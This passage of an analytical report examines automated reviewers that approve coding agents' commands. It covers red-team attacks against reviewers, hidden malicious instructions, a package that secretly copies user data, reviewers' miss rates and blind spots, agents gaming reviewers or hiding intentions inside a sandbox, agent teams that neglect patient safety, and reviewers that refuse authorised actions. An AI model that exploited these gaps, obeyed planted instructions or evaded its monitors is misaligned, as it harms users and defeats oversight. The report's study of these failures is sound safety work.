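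These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the systems flag 2,000 manual sessions and 5,000 automated ones. The manual rate of 6.3% would then mean 126 harmful sessions and the automated rate of 2.4% would mean 120, so the two modes would be about equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions it flagged.

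Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many engineers do this, manual approval covers the most dangerous work and would show more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers. The model that grades the sessions is also similar to the automated reviewer and may miss the same harmful commands, which would hide some of the reviewer's errors. The 2.4% is encouraging, but a fair comparison would assign the modes at random and have people grade a random sample of sessions.

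### Attacks and ambiguous requests

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for the reviewer's weak points by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the project, it missed 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer would miss attacks in ordinary work, because the test attacks were designed to make it fail.

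A second company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran with no permission checks. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so this result is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness.

Ordinary ambiguity may be harder for the reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents often got the same effect by editing files inside the project, and the reviewer doesn't examine those edits. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the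 acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases on purpose, so these rates don't apply to everyday use either.

Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

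A reviewer that reads only the command also can't see what the command will fetch. The developer Simon Willison describes instructions that tell an agent to download files with a package that secretly copies the user's data, before it runs a project's tests. The download looks like a normal preparation step. As with "python3 setup.py", approving it is a check only if somebody looks inside the package. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It has also written that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

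### Can human correction do harm?

A bolder argument for removing the human reviewer comes from medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030.

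The arithmetic behind this is simple. Correction improves the results only if

(1 − a) × r > a × b

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and b the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. Take a doctor who corrects 60% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers accuracy by almost 2 points, though she is as skilled as before. A doctor who approves everything changes nothing, so rubber-stamping wastes her time but doesn't make the answers worse.

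The essay relies partly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that adding AI help improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened results when the AI was better. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 mostly newer papers, found that people working with generative AI did better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. This comparison is demanding because the researchers learn which was better only from the results, which are partly due to chance.

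Weak automated reviewers can also do this kind of damage. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote code and another could change it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed work by Claude Opus 4.7, which was better at writing code, it fixed 3 failures and broke 13 working programs. With the roles reversed, Claude fixed 26 failures and broke 5 working programs.

The reasoning holds, but it assumes that the AI is better at the job that matters. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. In one comparison on difficult cases, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

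In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that better scores on separate tasks may not mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. That trial tested AI assistance, so it can't show how an AI working alone would do. The essay also assumes that the doctor has no information the AI lacks. But child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had heard the phone call, which wasn't available to the risk tool, and were often right to depart from its score.

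The argument applies less well to approving commands. A doctor can replace a right answer with a wrong one, but a developer can only stop a command, and a needless refusal usually causes a short delay. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $2,000 of damage, and each needless refusal wastes $0.50. A developer who refused only 14% of the harmful commands and 3% of the harmless ones would prevent an average of $0.28 of damage per command and waste about $0.015. The case for automating approvals therefore rests much more on the time people spend and the dangers they miss than on the harm done by their needless refusals.

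### What happens to the overseer's skill

The JAMA essay gives another reason to expect doctors to fall behind: they lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi share much of this worry but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that using agents weakens the judgement needed to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." They want developers and employers to support human overseers by, for example, having staff regularly work without AI and switch tasks before they tire.

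Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can make agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve any plan with a confident summary, training will favour confident summaries over plans that are easy to examine. An automated reviewer could create a similar incentive if developers trained agents to get past it. OpenAI already monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer.

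They also answer the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They expect some failures to remain however good the training is, because agents work for people with different and sometimes conflicting needs. This is a good reason to keep people who can recognise a failure, but a weaker reason to have them approve every command, since clicking through file listings gives a developer little practice at writing or judging code. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't compare the skills of people who approve commands with those of people who have stopped. Several of its proposals, such as machine checks for anything that needs no judgement, would reduce the number of approvals.

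### Who checks the reviewer?

Handing approvals to a program gives the overseer a new system to trust. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traced the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who pointed out that guards can't be trusted either. If a second guard watches the first, someone has to watch the second, and so on.

Economists disagree about whether the chain of monitors can end, because they make different assumptions. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that holds the monitor accountable for monitoring, even when nobody else can see what the monitor saw. Seeded errors apply a similar idea. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, concluded that "no one" will guard the guardians if monitors have no ethical motives, rewards and punishments are limited, and neighbours in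 the chain can make corrupt deals.

An automated reviewer doesn't take bribes, but its user sees little of what it does. In OpenAI's illustration, the user saw only three actions, all of which the reviewer had already refused. The user could learn from these that the reviewer was too strict, but would learn that it was too lax only when something broke. Reading the approved commands is slow, and few of them are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous ones, only about one approved command in 9,000 is dangerous. People are bad at spotting things that rare, so an audit of the reviewer needs seeded errors as well as a random sample.

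The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two sets. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Across the two sets, shared wrong answers were only 2 to 7 percentage points more common between models from the same developer, so buying the reviewer from another company may not help much.

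A model can also judge its own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge actions such as code changes. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction when the code appeared as its own earlier work in the conversation. It judged the same code more accurately in a fresh conversation. Simply telling the model that it had written the code did not cause this bias. Anthropic and OpenAI both review actions with a separate model call, which should avoid most of this bias but not the shared errors.

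Reviewing whole pieces of code is harder than reviewing single commands, and current models do it poorly. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 55 faulty changes that had passed the usual tests. Every model accepted at least 45% of them, even at the highest effort setting tested. Some of the tests that exposed the faults may have demanded more than the task required, so the true figure could be lower. Stricter reviewers tend to reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), seven of ten models accepted between 77% and 95% of wrong code, while the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of correct code. Adding reviewers doesn't avoid this trade-off. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second reviewer removed some errors but also refused actions the user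 had validly authorised.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

People in a group may each leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

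Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. A more capable model didn't always have a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

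On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model that read the transcripts and recorded the behaviors had each program's results, and the same explanation worked less well for the news task. All the agents were Claude models.

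These agents had no colleagues to offend, and their failure can be explained without anything like laziness, because a coder that worked only on its assigned part was following instructions. An automated reviewer that judges one command at a time could miss harm in the same way, since several commands that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

Having the coders review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when their instructions stressed safety. The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A company that adds a reviewing agent should therefore specify who is responsible for the complete result, or the reviewer may also leave safety to the others.

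### Which decisions to keep

A team can automate routine approvals and keep people for plans, irreversible actions and audits of the automated reviewer. *AutoAnalysis* gives this some support, since people and AI did better together when they divided the work. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, so dividing the work may not be the reason they did better.

The engineers in Vorwerck's article already work roughly this way. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. Both kept control of actions that could embarrass them in front of colleagues, as well as ones that could break something. However, these accounts come from satisfied customers, and none compares the harm done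 before and after the change.

Plans are worth a person's time because they establish what the user has agreed to, which the automated reviewer most often misjudges. If the developer had approved a plan to "delete old branches on this laptop and leave the shared server alone", the reviewer could have checked the deletion against an explicit limit. Users also reject plans far more often than single commands.

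The developer with five agents faced 1,000 requests a day and had one hour to spare. That hour is enough to review five plans at five minutes each, ten irreversible actions at two minutes each, and 30 randomly chosen approvals at 30 seconds each. Suppose one irreversible action in 50 is harmful, each harmful action would cost $2,000, and a check has an 80% chance of catching it. Each two-minute check then prevents an average of $32 of damage for $2 of the developer's time. The developer would also find a real error about once a week, which is often enough to give them a reason to keep looking. If the team keeps adding harmless actions to the list, the average check will prevent less damage and find errors less often.

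Somebody still has to decide which actions are routine, and an agent can do irreversible damage through actions that look minor, such as the file edits that escaped review in Ji's test. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where their reviewer doesn't check actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs that record both the agent's actions and the requests the reviewer approved. Auditors should sample from the whole log, because the reviewer's decisions cover only the actions sent to it for review.
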